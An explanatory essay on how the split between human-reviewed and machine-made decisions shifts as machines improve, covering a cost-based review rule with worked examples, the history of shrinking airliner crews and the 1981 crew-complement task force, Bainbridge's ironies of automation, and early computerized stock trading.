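# How the division of decisions between humans and machines shifts as machines improve

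## What decides which decisions a person reviews

Banks use software to approve or decline card payments. Airliners fly much of their route on autopilot, and AI agents (AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks) edit files and send messages for their users. In most of these settings, the machine makes some decisions alone, and people check others before they take effect. The *review boundary* is the cut-off between these two kinds of decisions.

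The more capable a machine is, the less people gain by checking its decisions, so fewer need review. *Capability* means how rarely the machine errs on a given kind of case, or how many kinds of case it can handle. But a *context change*, such as a new kind of fraud or a market crash, can make a machine err more often on cases it used to handle well. People may then need to check many more cases than they did the day before, and they may no longer have the staff to do it.

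### Acting, deciding and answering for the result

Three things can change separately when a machine takes over a decision: who carries it out, who has *decision authority* (the right to make the final choice when human and machine disagree), and who has *accountability* (the duty to answer for the outcome, legally or professionally).

On an airliner, the autopilot moves the controls and the pilot keeps all other duties. The US federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes the pilot "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority as to" it. The rule has no exception for when the autopilot is flying.

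A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to overrule it, so the machine decides each turn and lane change. California holds the manufacturer accountable for those decisions. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that police may send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation, and a memo to the industry, California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), set July 1 as the starting date. People still have some authority over the cars, because local emergency officials can declare an area closed, and manufacturers then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it.

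Formal arrangements can also differ from what happens in practice. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to more than 30 employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. The main finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* was that many employers who automate recruitment are probably letting machines make some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding is a poor guide to how common this is. Under the ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a decision counts as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved, and a recruiter who just passes on the machine's rankings presumably isn't. *Reliance* is how far a person in fact lets the machine decide, whatever the formal rules say.

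AI agents make the division between human and machine decisions even less clear, because their instructions are vague. According to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who delegate a task to an agent also give it considerable authority over how to do the task. The agent does not become accountable for how it uses that authority. A scientist who changes the settings of a large simulation knows that a careless change could hurt their own future, which makes them careful before anything goes wrong. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that when an AI agent makes the same change, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it rather than on the process that chose the action.

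Engineers have often held that humans must have final authority over automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, dispute this as a general principle, using the case of a driver who fails to brake when the car in front slows sharply. A computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. The warning prevents an accident only if the computer detects both the danger and the driver's failure to brake, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking requires only the two detections. In an invented example where each detection succeeds 95% of the time and drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings, the warning prevents about 72% of these accidents and automatic braking about 90%. But a false alarm does more harm when the car brakes automatically, because another car may hit it from behind, so the better choice depends on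 how often the computer mistakes a safe road for a dangerous one. Inagaki and Sheridan also doubt that it is wise to blame a driver who had no time to act merely because the driver formally had full authority.

### The review rule and where it comes from

As a basic rule, a person should review a case when the expected loss from a machine error (the chance of an error times the loss it would cause) exceeds the cost of the review.

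C. K. Chow gave this idea an early formal statement in work on pattern recognition. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters, and assigned weights to errors, correct readings and "rejections", where the machine declines to answer. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), set out an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between a system's error rate and its rejection rate. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a modern version. If rejecting a case costs *c*, on a scale where an error costs 1, the machine should reject whenever the probability that its best answer is correct is 1 − *c* or less. For example, if a review costs a twentieth as much as an error, people should review every case on which the machine is at most 95% sure.

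This works only if someone knows the probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021), a survey of systems that can pass difficult cases to a human expert, distinguishes two reasons for a machine to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, because the available information doesn't settle the answer or the model is too simple to capture the pattern, or it may be novel, too unlike anything in the training data. Past records show roughly how often the machine gets ambiguous cases wrong, but there are no such records for novel cases, and a change in context produces many of them at once.

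The harm an error does and the effort a review takes vary at least as much as the probabilities do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists properties of a task that should affect how people delegate it, and two of them bear directly on the rule. Reversibility affects how much harm an error does. A bad draft of an email does little damage, but nobody can take back a sent email or easily restore a deleted database. Verifiability affects how much effort a review takes. A computer can easily check a formal proof, while checking open-ended research takes expensive labor. An agent that errs equally often when drafting and sending emails might therefore sensibly write drafts alone and wait for approval before sending them.

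### A worked example

Suppose an error costs $1,000, a review costs $50, and reviewers catch every error. Case difficulty, *s*, is spread evenly from 0 (trivial) to 1 (hardest). The machine errs with probability *a*·*s*, where *a* is its error rate on the hardest cases and falls as the machine improves.

If nobody reviews a case, the expected loss is $1,000 × *a* × *s*. A review costs $50 of a person's time, so people review only the cases where *s* is greater than 0.05/*a*, which make up a share of 1 − 0.05/*a* of all cases. Once *a* falls to 0.05, the expected loss on even the hardest case is no more than $50, so people review none.

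| Error rate on the hardest cases (*a*) | Review boundary (*s*) | Share people review | Errors that get through, per 1,000 cases | Total cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 90% | 2.5 | $47.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% | 6.3 | $43.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 50% | 12.5 | $37.50 |
| 0.06 | 0.83 | 17% | 20.8 | $29.17 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | none | 25.0 | $25.00 |
| 0.02 | none needed | none | 10.0 | $10.00 |

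As the machine improves from 0.5 to 0.05, the errors column rises tenfold because people review fewer decisions. When the machine is poor, people check nearly everything and catch nearly every error. As it gets better, dropping checks saves more than the extra errors cost. Further improvement reduces the number of errors only after the last review has been dropped. This is Chow's trade-off between errors and rejections, and it is rational as long as the $1,000 covers all the harm an error does. If part of the harm falls on people outside the organization, the total cost in the last column is too low and the boundary is in the wrong place.

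The example also shows that the share of decisions people should review is more sensitive to *a* when the machine is good. Raising *a* from 0.05 to 0.06 increases the share from 0% to 17%, while raising *a* from 0.50 to 0.51 increases it only from 90.0% to 90.2%.

If a context change raises *a* from 0.06 to 0.2, the boundary falls from 0.83 to 0.25, and the share of cases for review rises from about 17% to 75%. An organization that handles 1,000 cases an hour would immediately need 750 reviews an hour instead of 167, or 4.5 times as many. Whether it can do them depends on its *review capacity*, the number of cases per hour that the available people can check properly. An organization that had been watching its costs would have had little reason to keep capacity much above 167.

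If the boundary stays where it was, the average cost per case rises from about $29 to about $78. Moving it to the right place would lower the cost to about $44. Having people review every case would cost $50, so until somebody moves the boundary, the organization would be better off ignoring the machine's answers.

Someone also has to notice such a change first. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) assume in their model that after the change, the same reported confidence score goes with a higher real risk of error. A rule that sends people every case below 95% confidence would keep sending roughly the same cases as before, despite the higher risk.

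### Equilibrium, stability, tipping points and hysteresis

An *equilibrium* is a division of decisions that nobody with a say in it has reason to change, given present capability and costs. At *a* = 0.1 the example has exactly one, with the boundary at 0.5. It is also *stable*, meaning the system returns to it after a small disturbance. If a manager raises the boundary to 0.6 to save on reviews, the organization saves $50 on each case between 0.5 and 0.6 but takes on an expected loss of $50 to $60. Lowering the boundary to 0.4 also loses money, because the added reviews cost more than the losses they prevent. The organization therefore has a reason to return to 0.5 after either change.

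A *tipping point* is a level past which the system moves to a different equilibrium instead of returning. The jump from 17% to 75% is large, but it is not an example of one, because the boundary follows *a*, and if *a* falls back to 0.06, the share returns to 17%. A fast change alone is therefore weak evidence that anything has tipped. In *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions*, Lenton, Powell and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that some changes in technologies and habits spread quickly but later reversed, such as the drop in traffic during the COVID-19 pandemic.

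The example lacks feedback. According to Lenton and colleagues, balancing feedback keeps a system in its current state, and the system tips when reinforcing feedback (change that causes more change in the same direction) overwhelms the balancing feedback. We can add feedback to the example by assuming that a review costs $50 as long as the organization keeps a review team, and $100 if it has no team and must bring in outsiders.

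When *a* = 0.08, an organization with a team puts the boundary at 0.625, and its people review 37.5% of cases. In an organization without a team, a review would have to save more than $100, but the expected loss on even the hardest case is only $80, so nobody reviews anything. Both arrangements are stable equilibria, even though the machine and the cases are identical. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* includes a similar example from ecology, in which a shallow lake can stay either clear and full of plants or murky with algae under the same outside conditions.

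Suppose the organization with a team gets a better machine, and *a* falls from 0.08 to 0.05. Reviews dwindle to nothing, and the organization disbands the team. When a change in context later raises *a* back to 0.08, the reviews do not resume. Each case costs $40 on average, instead of the roughly $34 it would have cost with the team still in place. This is *hysteresis*, or dependence on history, in which undoing the cause of a shift does not by itself undo the shift.

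Reviews resume only when *a* rises above 0.10, because the hardest cases are then worth $100 to check. The organization hires again, the cost of a review returns to $50, and the share that people review jumps from zero to about half. *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system* defines a tipping point as a threshold at which a small disturbance may cause an abrupt shift, which fits the jump at 0.10. The tipping point at 0.05 is much harder to spot, because the share had already been shrinking smoothly and losing the team makes no visible difference until conditions get worse.

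A patient organization could avoid the trap by never disbanding its review team, or by paying for some reviews at a loss until it had a team again. So the assumption doesn't prove that real organizations get stuck, but it does show what to look for, namely something that makes review harder to restart than to stop.

### What the simple rule leaves out

Reviewers miss some errors, especially when they are tired. If they catch only a fraction *q* of the machine's errors, a review is worth less and the boundary rises to 0.05/(*q*·*a*). At *a* = 0.1, perfect reviewers should see 50% of cases, reviewers who catch 70% of errors should see about 29%, and reviewers who catch half should see none. Giving less work to worse reviewers is sensible at any given moment, but if they lose skill through lack of practice, the rule could then give them even less. Fatigue also limits how many cases one person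 can review well, which a flat price of $50 per review does not reflect. Tomašev and colleagues apply the management concept of "span of control", the number of workers one manager can handle, and argue that it is crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can reliably oversee.

A fixed review cost also doesn't account for a shortage of staff. Wang and Rachev think it may suit crowdsourcing, where someone can always pay for one more answer, but call it "fundamentally flawed" for a company with a fixed team of experts. In their version of the rule, a case goes to a person only if the expected loss from an error is at least the review fee plus the cost of delaying every other case waiting for review. Which cases people review then depends on how busy they are as well as how good the machine is.

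Sometimes rules, not the organization, set the boundary, and rules change slowly. UK law generally prohibited wholly automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, with narrow exceptions. On February 5, 2026, it began allowing them with safeguards, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO opened its consultation on matching guidance on March 31, almost two months after the new provisions took effect. Its evidence on hiring all predates the change. Some of the employers it covers may have qualified for an exception, but practice seems to have moved ahead of the law.

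The rule also leaves out competition between organizations. Suppose that a company with *a* = 0.1 reviews half its cases, at a total cost of $37.50 per case, and that a rival with the same machine has to pay for only half the harm its errors do. An error costs the rival $500, so reviewing even the hardest case would save it no more than the $50 a review costs, and it reviews nothing. It pays $25 per case, and its customers or other outsiders bear another $25. The total cost is $50 per case, which is more than the careful company's $37.50. But the rival can charge $12.50 less, and the careful company may have to cut its reviews to keep its customers.

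## Airliner crews shrink from five to two, 1914–1989

A jet airliner of the 1950s might have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Two pilots now do the same tasks with much more help from the aircraft, according to *Crewing Configuration for Single Pilot Operations*. Better machines made it possible to do without the other three, but American pilots, airlines and regulators argued for more than thirty years about whether it was safe to fly without a flight engineer.

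### The first autopilot and the growing crew

On June 18, 1914, the American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic stabilizer at a contest for safer aircraft near Paris. A spinning gyroscope keeps its orientation when an aircraft tilts, so the device could detect a tilt and move the controls to correct it. According to *Aircrew and Automation* (1985), Sperry flew past the crowd standing up with both hands in the air, while his mechanic, Emile Cachin, walked out on a wing without upsetting the aircraft's balance. The contest had 57 entrants, and HistoryNet reports that only Sperry's aircraft had a gyroscopic stabilizer.

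The stabilizer could hold an aircraft level, but the crew still decided where it went, and nobody lost a job to the device. Crews grew over the next thirty years, according to *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). In 1931 US rules required a copilot only on aircraft that could carry 15 passengers or weighed at least 15,000 pounds, and most airliners flew with one pilot. Two pilots became usual from 1933. Pan American began carrying a mechanic on some aircraft that year to make repairs in flight and at remote stops, and in 1935 it made the flight engineer a regular crew member on its flying boats.

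Radio operators and navigators flew mainly on long routes, especially over oceans. Airlines stopped needing radio operators once pilots could talk to controllers directly, without a Morse code specialist. Navigators remained until around 1970, when inertial navigation systems, which work out an aircraft's position from its own movements, became widespread. In both cases, the new equipment made the job easy enough for pilots to do while flying, but it still added to their work. At official hearings on crew size in 1947, American pilots and flight engineers already cited constant radio communication and increasingly difficult navigation as reasons to have a third person in the cockpit.

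### The Fitts list

In 1951, ten psychologists tried to work out in general terms which tasks people should leave to machines. They wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) for a US board that was planning the future of air traffic control. They thought a future system might run entirely by itself, run by itself while people monitored it, leave certain critical functions to people, or keep people in charge with better displays and communications. To help choose, they compared people with the machines of the day. Engineers came to call this comparison the Fitts list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts.

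| What people did better in 1951 | What machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
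| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some entries rested on measurements. In one flight experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instruments. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start leveling the aircraft, and an autopilot would have responded much faster. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion. They also warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would build.

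Fitts and colleagues worried about the tasks people would be left with if designers applied the list literally and gave each task to whichever side did it better. Someone who watches an automatic system for long periods gets bored and inattentive, but to take over in an emergency, that person has to understand what is happening and what happened shortly before. Fitts and colleagues called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping a person alert, and proposed that machines should monitor people instead. A machine could, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

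They also suspected that people cope better than machines with overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely during disasters when people familiar with the exchanges believed human operators could have put at least some calls through. The same argument came up thirty years later in the dispute over the flight engineer.

### Automatic landing

Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings by October 1958, according to *The development of Automatic Landing*, a discussion on a pilots' forum. Airline passengers first experienced part of the technique on June 10, 1965, when a British European Airways Trident carrying 80 passengers landed at London's Heathrow airport. *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a trade journal note from that summer, says the Air Registration Board had approved the system a week earlier, on June 3.

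The approval covered "Autoflare", which automates the flare, the raising of the nose just before touchdown. Another forum discussion, *The first autoland in commercial service?*, adds that the weather was fair and that Pan American claimed a "first" of its own. The pilots could see the runway clearly, so they could judge whether the machine was landing properly and presumably take over if it was not.

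The regulator extended the approval to worse visibility in stages. In a Category 2 landing, pilots must still see the runway or its lights before the last 100 feet or so of the descent, while in Category 3B they may see almost nothing before touchdown. *Trident autoland* dates the full Category 2 approval to February 1968, Category 3A to May 1972 and Category 3B to 1975. These dates come from a forum post, not the regulator's files. If they are right, the move from landings that pilots could check by eye to landings they could not took about ten years.

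In fog, pilots can't see well enough to catch the machine's errors, so something else has to. The 1965 system was "duplex", with two channels. If the two disagree, there is no way to tell which is faulty, so the pilot has to take over. A "triplex" system has three channels, and if one fails, the system can follow the two that still agree and continue the landing. The Trident's triplex system was approved for Category 2 in September 1968, but it did not reduce the size of the crew. The arrangement was close to what Fitts and colleagues had recommended, except that here machines were monitoring other machines.

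### The weight rule and the Boeing 737

Flight engineers managed the engines, fuel and other systems, usually from a panel behind the pilots. In 1948 US regulators required one on every transport aircraft certified for a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. The rule followed a series of accidents involving four-engine aircraft, and pilots and flight engineers had argued for a third crew member. Most manufacturers and the airlines' trade association had opposed it, arguing that domestic flights no longer needed someone to do repairs at remote airfields. The exceptions were Lockheed, which had designed its Constellation for a crew of three, and Eastern and TWA, which had committed to that aircraft.

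Weight is a poor measure of cockpit workload. In April 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight rule for newer aircraft with criteria based on workload. It approved the McDonnell Douglas DC-9 for two pilots the same year. Automation was part of the reason, but the designers had also put the flight controls within reach of both pilots and the indicators within their view, and had simplified other systems.

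The Boeing 737 received approval for two pilots in 1967, but for years some airlines flew it with three crew members and others with two. After a long trial at United Air Lines, federal arbitrators concluded that two pilots should eventually be enough, but that a third person would make flying it safer while the aircraft was new. In 1970 an arbitration panel therefore required a crew of three on United's 737s for the next union contract. Western, Wien and Frontier followed.

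In 1971 an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the 737 with two pilots because it flew in light traffic and fair weather, but endorsed a crew of three for other 737 operations in the United States. In 1973 another arbitrator decided that Wien's conditions were more like United's than Aloha's, and kept the third crew member. Both arbitrators divided the work according to flying conditions as well as the machine's capability.

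Contracts also gave pilots a say in when crew size could change. Frontier's pilots accepted a crew of two in 1976. Wien's went on strike in 1977 when the company removed the third person, and the strike lasted until 1979, when a presidential board settled it with a crew of two. That left United and Western as the only US airlines that flew the 737 with three. The aircraft had hardly changed in the meantime, so improvements to it can't explain most of this history. Experience with two-pilot aircraft and bargaining between airlines and unions probably explain more.

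### The task force of 1981

In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, to fly with two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, objected strongly, and Boeing was planning two-pilot cockpits for its 757 and 767. The FAA would normally have handled the question of crew size itself, but it then had neither an administrator nor a deputy. On March 5, 1981, President Reagan appointed a three-member task force and gave it 120 days. Its chairman, John McLucas, was a former head of the FAA. The other members were Fred Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at a NASA research center, and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general.

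Most supporters of the third crew member argued that a third person provided an extra margin when something such as bad weather, a failed system or heavy traffic suddenly increased the workload. They did not argue that two-pilot aircraft were unsafe. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed so much work that a third person would be bored and might distract the pilots. McLucas and colleagues rejected the idea that the dispute was simply about jobs and profits. They noticed that pilots used to three-person crews doubted that two-person crews were as safe, while most pilots used to two-person crews did not.

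#### What the accident records showed

Both sides cited accident statistics, and the results depended heavily on which accidents they counted. An FAA study had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews after removing accidents that the crew could not have influenced. The task force applied the same criteria more consistently and removed 50 more accidents, after which the two-person rate was slightly but not significantly higher. Boeing claimed that two-person crews were safer. ALPA complained that Boeing's three-person group included wide-body aircraft, which had more accidents, but ALPA then added turboprops to the two-person group, which raised that group's rate.

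The task force then made its own comparison, using 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets. It called 74 of them "crew-related" because investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| US passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
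| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The task force found only the difference in the first row statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. Crew-related accidents are a better test, but the result depends on whether they are counted per departure or per hour. Two-person crews had a slightly lower accident rate per departure but a rate about 65% higher per hour. The two measures differ because three-person crews flew longer flights, averaging about 1.8 hours against 0.9, as the ratios in the table imply. The task force preferred to count per departure, since most accidents happen near airports.

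The accident counts are also small. The published rates imply that about 23 of the 74 crew-related accidents involved two-person crews and about 51 three-person crews. A rough 95% confidence interval for the two-person rate per departure runs from about half the three-person rate to about 1.4 times it. The task force called the records "statistically indistinguishable" and then judged two-person crews "at least as safe", which is a stronger claim than these figures alone can support. The figures do make it unlikely that removing the third person had doubled the risk.

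Other records pointed in different directions:

- In voluntary reports to NASA, two-person crews more often described straying from their assigned altitude, and the difference was probably significant. They also reported more trouble with distractions. The task force gave this little weight, because nobody verified the reports and most did not state the crew size.
- Three-person crews reported more near collisions per departure (25.17 per million, against 15.09) but slightly fewer per hour. An extra person might cause fewer near collisions and still notice more of them, so these figures are hard to interpret.
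- When a three-person crew spotted conflicting traffic in time to avoid it, the third member saw it first in 37% of cases. That is about what one would expect if all three were equally good lookouts, even though the third seat had a worse view. The reports can't show how often the pilots would have seen the traffic a moment later anyway.
- In a study of landing accidents, the third member had warned the pilot of a deviation in only 2 of 12 approaches. The task force took this as evidence against the value of a third monitor, but a study of accidents leaves out the approaches on which a warning prevented one.

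#### What the workload tests measured

Douglas had listed the observable tasks in the cockpit and compared the time they took with the time available. The DC-9-80 did well on this measure because a digital flight guidance system replaced several separate controls and other changes removed tasks. But the method did not measure mental effort. Two airline pilots who flew the DC-9-80 testified that the new system reduced their workload but that they still had to monitor it. ALPA also complained that Douglas used an average workload, which could hide short peaks, and these matter most if the third person is there to help at the worst moments.

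Douglas and the FAA had also flown the aircraft as a "mini-airline". Crews worked three days in a row on realistic routes, with busy traffic, equipment failures and simulated emergencies, including a pilot's incapacitation. All the evaluators thought two pilots could fly the aircraft safely. ALPA pointed out that the pilots had made numerous errors even though the recorded workload was never high.

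ALPA wanted simulator trials that compared two-person with three-person crews. The FAA believed the law allowed it only to accept or reject the crew a manufacturer proposed, so it had tested whether two were enough and not whether three would be safer. The task force opposed such trials because it thought training, experience, personality and cockpit design affected performance too much for any practical experiment to isolate the effect of crew size. That may be right, but it also meant nobody could say how much safety a third person would add, if any.

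Pilots also pointed out that airlines may dispatch an aircraft with certain equipment out of order, sometimes including the automatic equipment that had justified the smaller crew. The task force judged that the FAA had dealt with this adequately for the DC-9-80, but recommended that future approvals test combinations of failures. Without such tests, a crew large enough for normal operation could prove too small when several systems were out.

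#### The ruling and the larger Boeings

On July 2, 1981, the task force unanimously concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that adding a third person "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It provisionally reached the same conclusion about the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which had not yet been certified. It also asked the FAA to hire more software expertise, use airline pilots in its evaluations and improve its measures of workload.

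Boeing had planned to certify the 767 with three crew members first and two later. After the ruling, it changed the cockpit to suit two. The 767 entered US airline service with two pilots in 1982, and the 757 did so in 1983. The task force had also found that an aircraft's size alone did not make a third crew member necessary, even on long routes, provided that airlines carried relief crews on very long flights. This finding removed an obvious objection to a two-person cockpit in the later Boeing 747-400, although the task force did not examine that aircraft. Earlier passenger 747s had a flight engineer, but the 747-400 entered service in 1989 with a cockpit for two.

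Going back to a crew of three would now be much harder than it had been with the 737. An airline can put a third person in a spare seat, but it can't easily give that person useful work if the cockpit has no engineer's panel and the aircraft manages its own systems. The next proposed step is a single pilot, but *Single-pilot airline operations* notes that international rules still require two on large commercial aircraft.

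The task force's accident figures for two-person crews came from the BAC-111, the 737 and earlier DC-9s, which had conventional instruments and much less automation than the 757 and 767 would have. The figures showed that two people could fly those jets about as safely as three-person crews flew theirs, but they were not evidence of how years of supervising computers would affect pilots. The task force accepted that past accidents were not enough to decide the question for future aircraft, and it expected the pilot's role to change significantly over the next twenty years.

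### Why a fixed list fails

By this time some researchers had come to see automation as a matter of degree. In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything, and at levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or recommends one. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves. At level 6 it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterward. At level 10 it decides what to do and whether to tell the person.

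The review boundary falls between levels 6 and 7, because from level 7 on nobody can check a decision before it takes effect. Review at level 6 is unreliable, though, since a person who doesn't object may agree or may not be paying attention. The Trident's automatic flare in fair weather was close to level 6, because the pilot could see the runway and intervene.

In 1980 Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry published a paper on the promises and problems of flight-deck automation. The task force knew their work, and one of its staff, Deborah Boehm-Davis, had written a report with them on the same subject. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cites their examples of people making the same kinds of errors in setting up and monitoring automatic equipment when it gave them too little feedback. She also cites them on "graceful degradation", which lists of the Fitts type present as a human strength,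 meaning that people get worse gradually instead of failing all at once. In an automatic system this would be a drawback, because a gradual failure is harder to notice, so Bainbridge concludes that machines should fail obviously.

Fitts and colleagues compared people with the machines of 1951, and any entry on their list could change as machines improve. Updating the list would fix that, but changes in the people are harder to allow for. A pilot who lands by hand every day stays good at it, while one who mostly watches an autopilot may not. If designers give a task to the machine because it is slightly better, the person may become much worse at that task and still have to do it when the machine fails. Designers who use the list treat human ability as something they can measure beforehand, but it depends partly on which tasks they give the machine.

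The best division may also change from minute to minute. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which a computer took over some decisions depending on how busy the operator was. When the operator was controlling by hand, the computer stepped in if one other task was waiting, but when an autopilot was on, it stepped in only if three were waiting. A list of what people do best could not produce that rule, because the abilities of the operator and the computer were the same in both cases.

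de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list against critics such as Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. They argue that it was never meant as a design procedure and that it captures the most important regularity in automation: people automate a function when the machine does it better. More detailed methods include more factors, they add, but tend to apply to fewer situations. This seems a fair defense of the general principle, and it helps explain why crews shrank. But it doesn't rescue the entries in the table, and it gives little guidance on what to do about the tasks left over.

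### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined those leftover tasks in her paper. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from aircraft.

1. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable. But designers make errors too, and they leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support.
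2. The operator now has two main jobs: to watch the automatic system, and to take over or call for help when it goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. It also tends to happen when something unusual is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than before, not less.
4. It requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire by using it and seeing the results. Operators who once worked by hand still have that knowledge, but the next generation may never acquire it.
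5. It requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up. Somebody who has to take over suddenly has no time for that.
6. Watching isn't easy either. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a source on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
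7. If the computer makes decisions faster and uses more information than a person can, the person can't check them as they happen. At most, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. Yet the designers installed the computer because they thought human judgment was not good enough.

Steps 3 to 5 concern what happens after the machine fails, and steps 6 and 7 concern whether anyone will notice the failure. An automatic system can make a growing fault even harder to notice by correcting for it, so that everything looks normal until the system can't correct any more.

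Some of the experiments Bainbridge cites found that automation helped, and she did not conclude that people should automate less. In one pair of results, people did better by hand when they controlled a single thing, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Her paper relies mostly on psychology and small studies, and it gives no estimate of how often these problems cause accidents.

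The argument does expose a gap in the 1981 inquiry. The task force asked whether two pilots could handle the workload, including in emergencies. The pilots in those tests had learned to fly in older cockpits, so the tests could not show how well a pilot would take over after a career spent mostly supervising automation.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how easily a process can be stopped. One that is cheap and simple to shut down can be shut down automatically, but an aircraft in flight has to stay under control, so its crew must be able to take over. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. Training should also cover general problem-solving strategies, because simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She adds that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to intervene,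 may need the greatest investment in training. An airline that saves a flight engineer's salary might therefore have to spend some of that money on training its remaining pilots.

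## Computers enter stock trading and mortgage lending, 1976–2008

On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the people whose work computers might take over owned the exchange, whereas pilots and flight engineers had a say in who flew an airliner but did not own the airlines. The exchange's owners welcomed machines that brought them orders faster but resisted machines that would fill the orders. Mortgage lenders resisted much less. The first statistical system for judging home loans appeared in 1995, and by 2002 lenders were using such systems for about two-thirds of home loans. Computerized trading went through a sudden test in 1987, and computerized mortgage lending went through one in 2007.

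### Electronic orders, human prices

Each stock on the NYSE had a specialist, a dealer with the sole right to make a market in it and a duty to keep trading orderly. In March 1976 the exchange introduced the Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT), which sent small orders to the specialist electronically instead of through a broker on the trading floor. At first DOT accepted orders to trade at the market price only if they were for fewer than 200 shares. SuperDOT succeeded it in November 1984 and by the following year accepted such orders for up to 2,099 shares during the trading day.

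The computer delivered the order, but the specialist still decided how to fill it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, was pressing the NYSE to modernize. But the floor members who governed the exchange supported only technology that did not change their own position, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. In 1978 a new network linked the NYSE with the regional exchanges, but it printed orders on paper for a specialist to execute. Bill Lupien, who had suggested the link, later said that the engineers could have automated execution too, but the NYSE "didn't want to". The arrangement was stable as long as the floor members governed the exchange.

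Specialists could not delay a small order for long, though. If a specialist had not reported a trade within three minutes, the exchange confirmed it at a reference price (Carlson 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*). If nobody else had taken the other side, the specialist had to take it.

### How portfolio insurance works

DOT also made it practical to trade hundreds of stocks at once. In program trading, computers quickly place orders for a whole basket of stocks when certain conditions are met. Two kinds of program trading mattered in 1987, and both involved stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500.

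Index arbitrage exploits gaps between the prices of the futures and the stocks. If the futures are cheaper, the trader buys them and sells the stocks. This usually closes the gap and also carries selling pressure from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

Portfolio insurance is meant to limit a fund's losses. A computer model calculates how much of the fund should be in stocks and how much in cash at each level of the market, and the fund sells stocks (or, more cheaply, futures) as prices fall. The models came from the theory of stock options, but a simpler rule illustrates how the strategy works. Suppose a manager wants to keep a $100 million fund from ever falling below $80 million, and always holds stock worth three times the difference between the fund's value and that floor. The fund starts with $60 million in stock and $40 million in cash.

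| Stock index | Fund value | Stock held before selling | Stock the rule allows | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100.0m | $60.0m | $60.0m | none |
| 90 | $94.0m | $54.0m | $42.0m | $12.0m |
| 81 | $89.8m | $37.8m | $29.4m | $8.4m |
| 72.9 | $86.9m | $26.5m | $20.6m | $5.9m |

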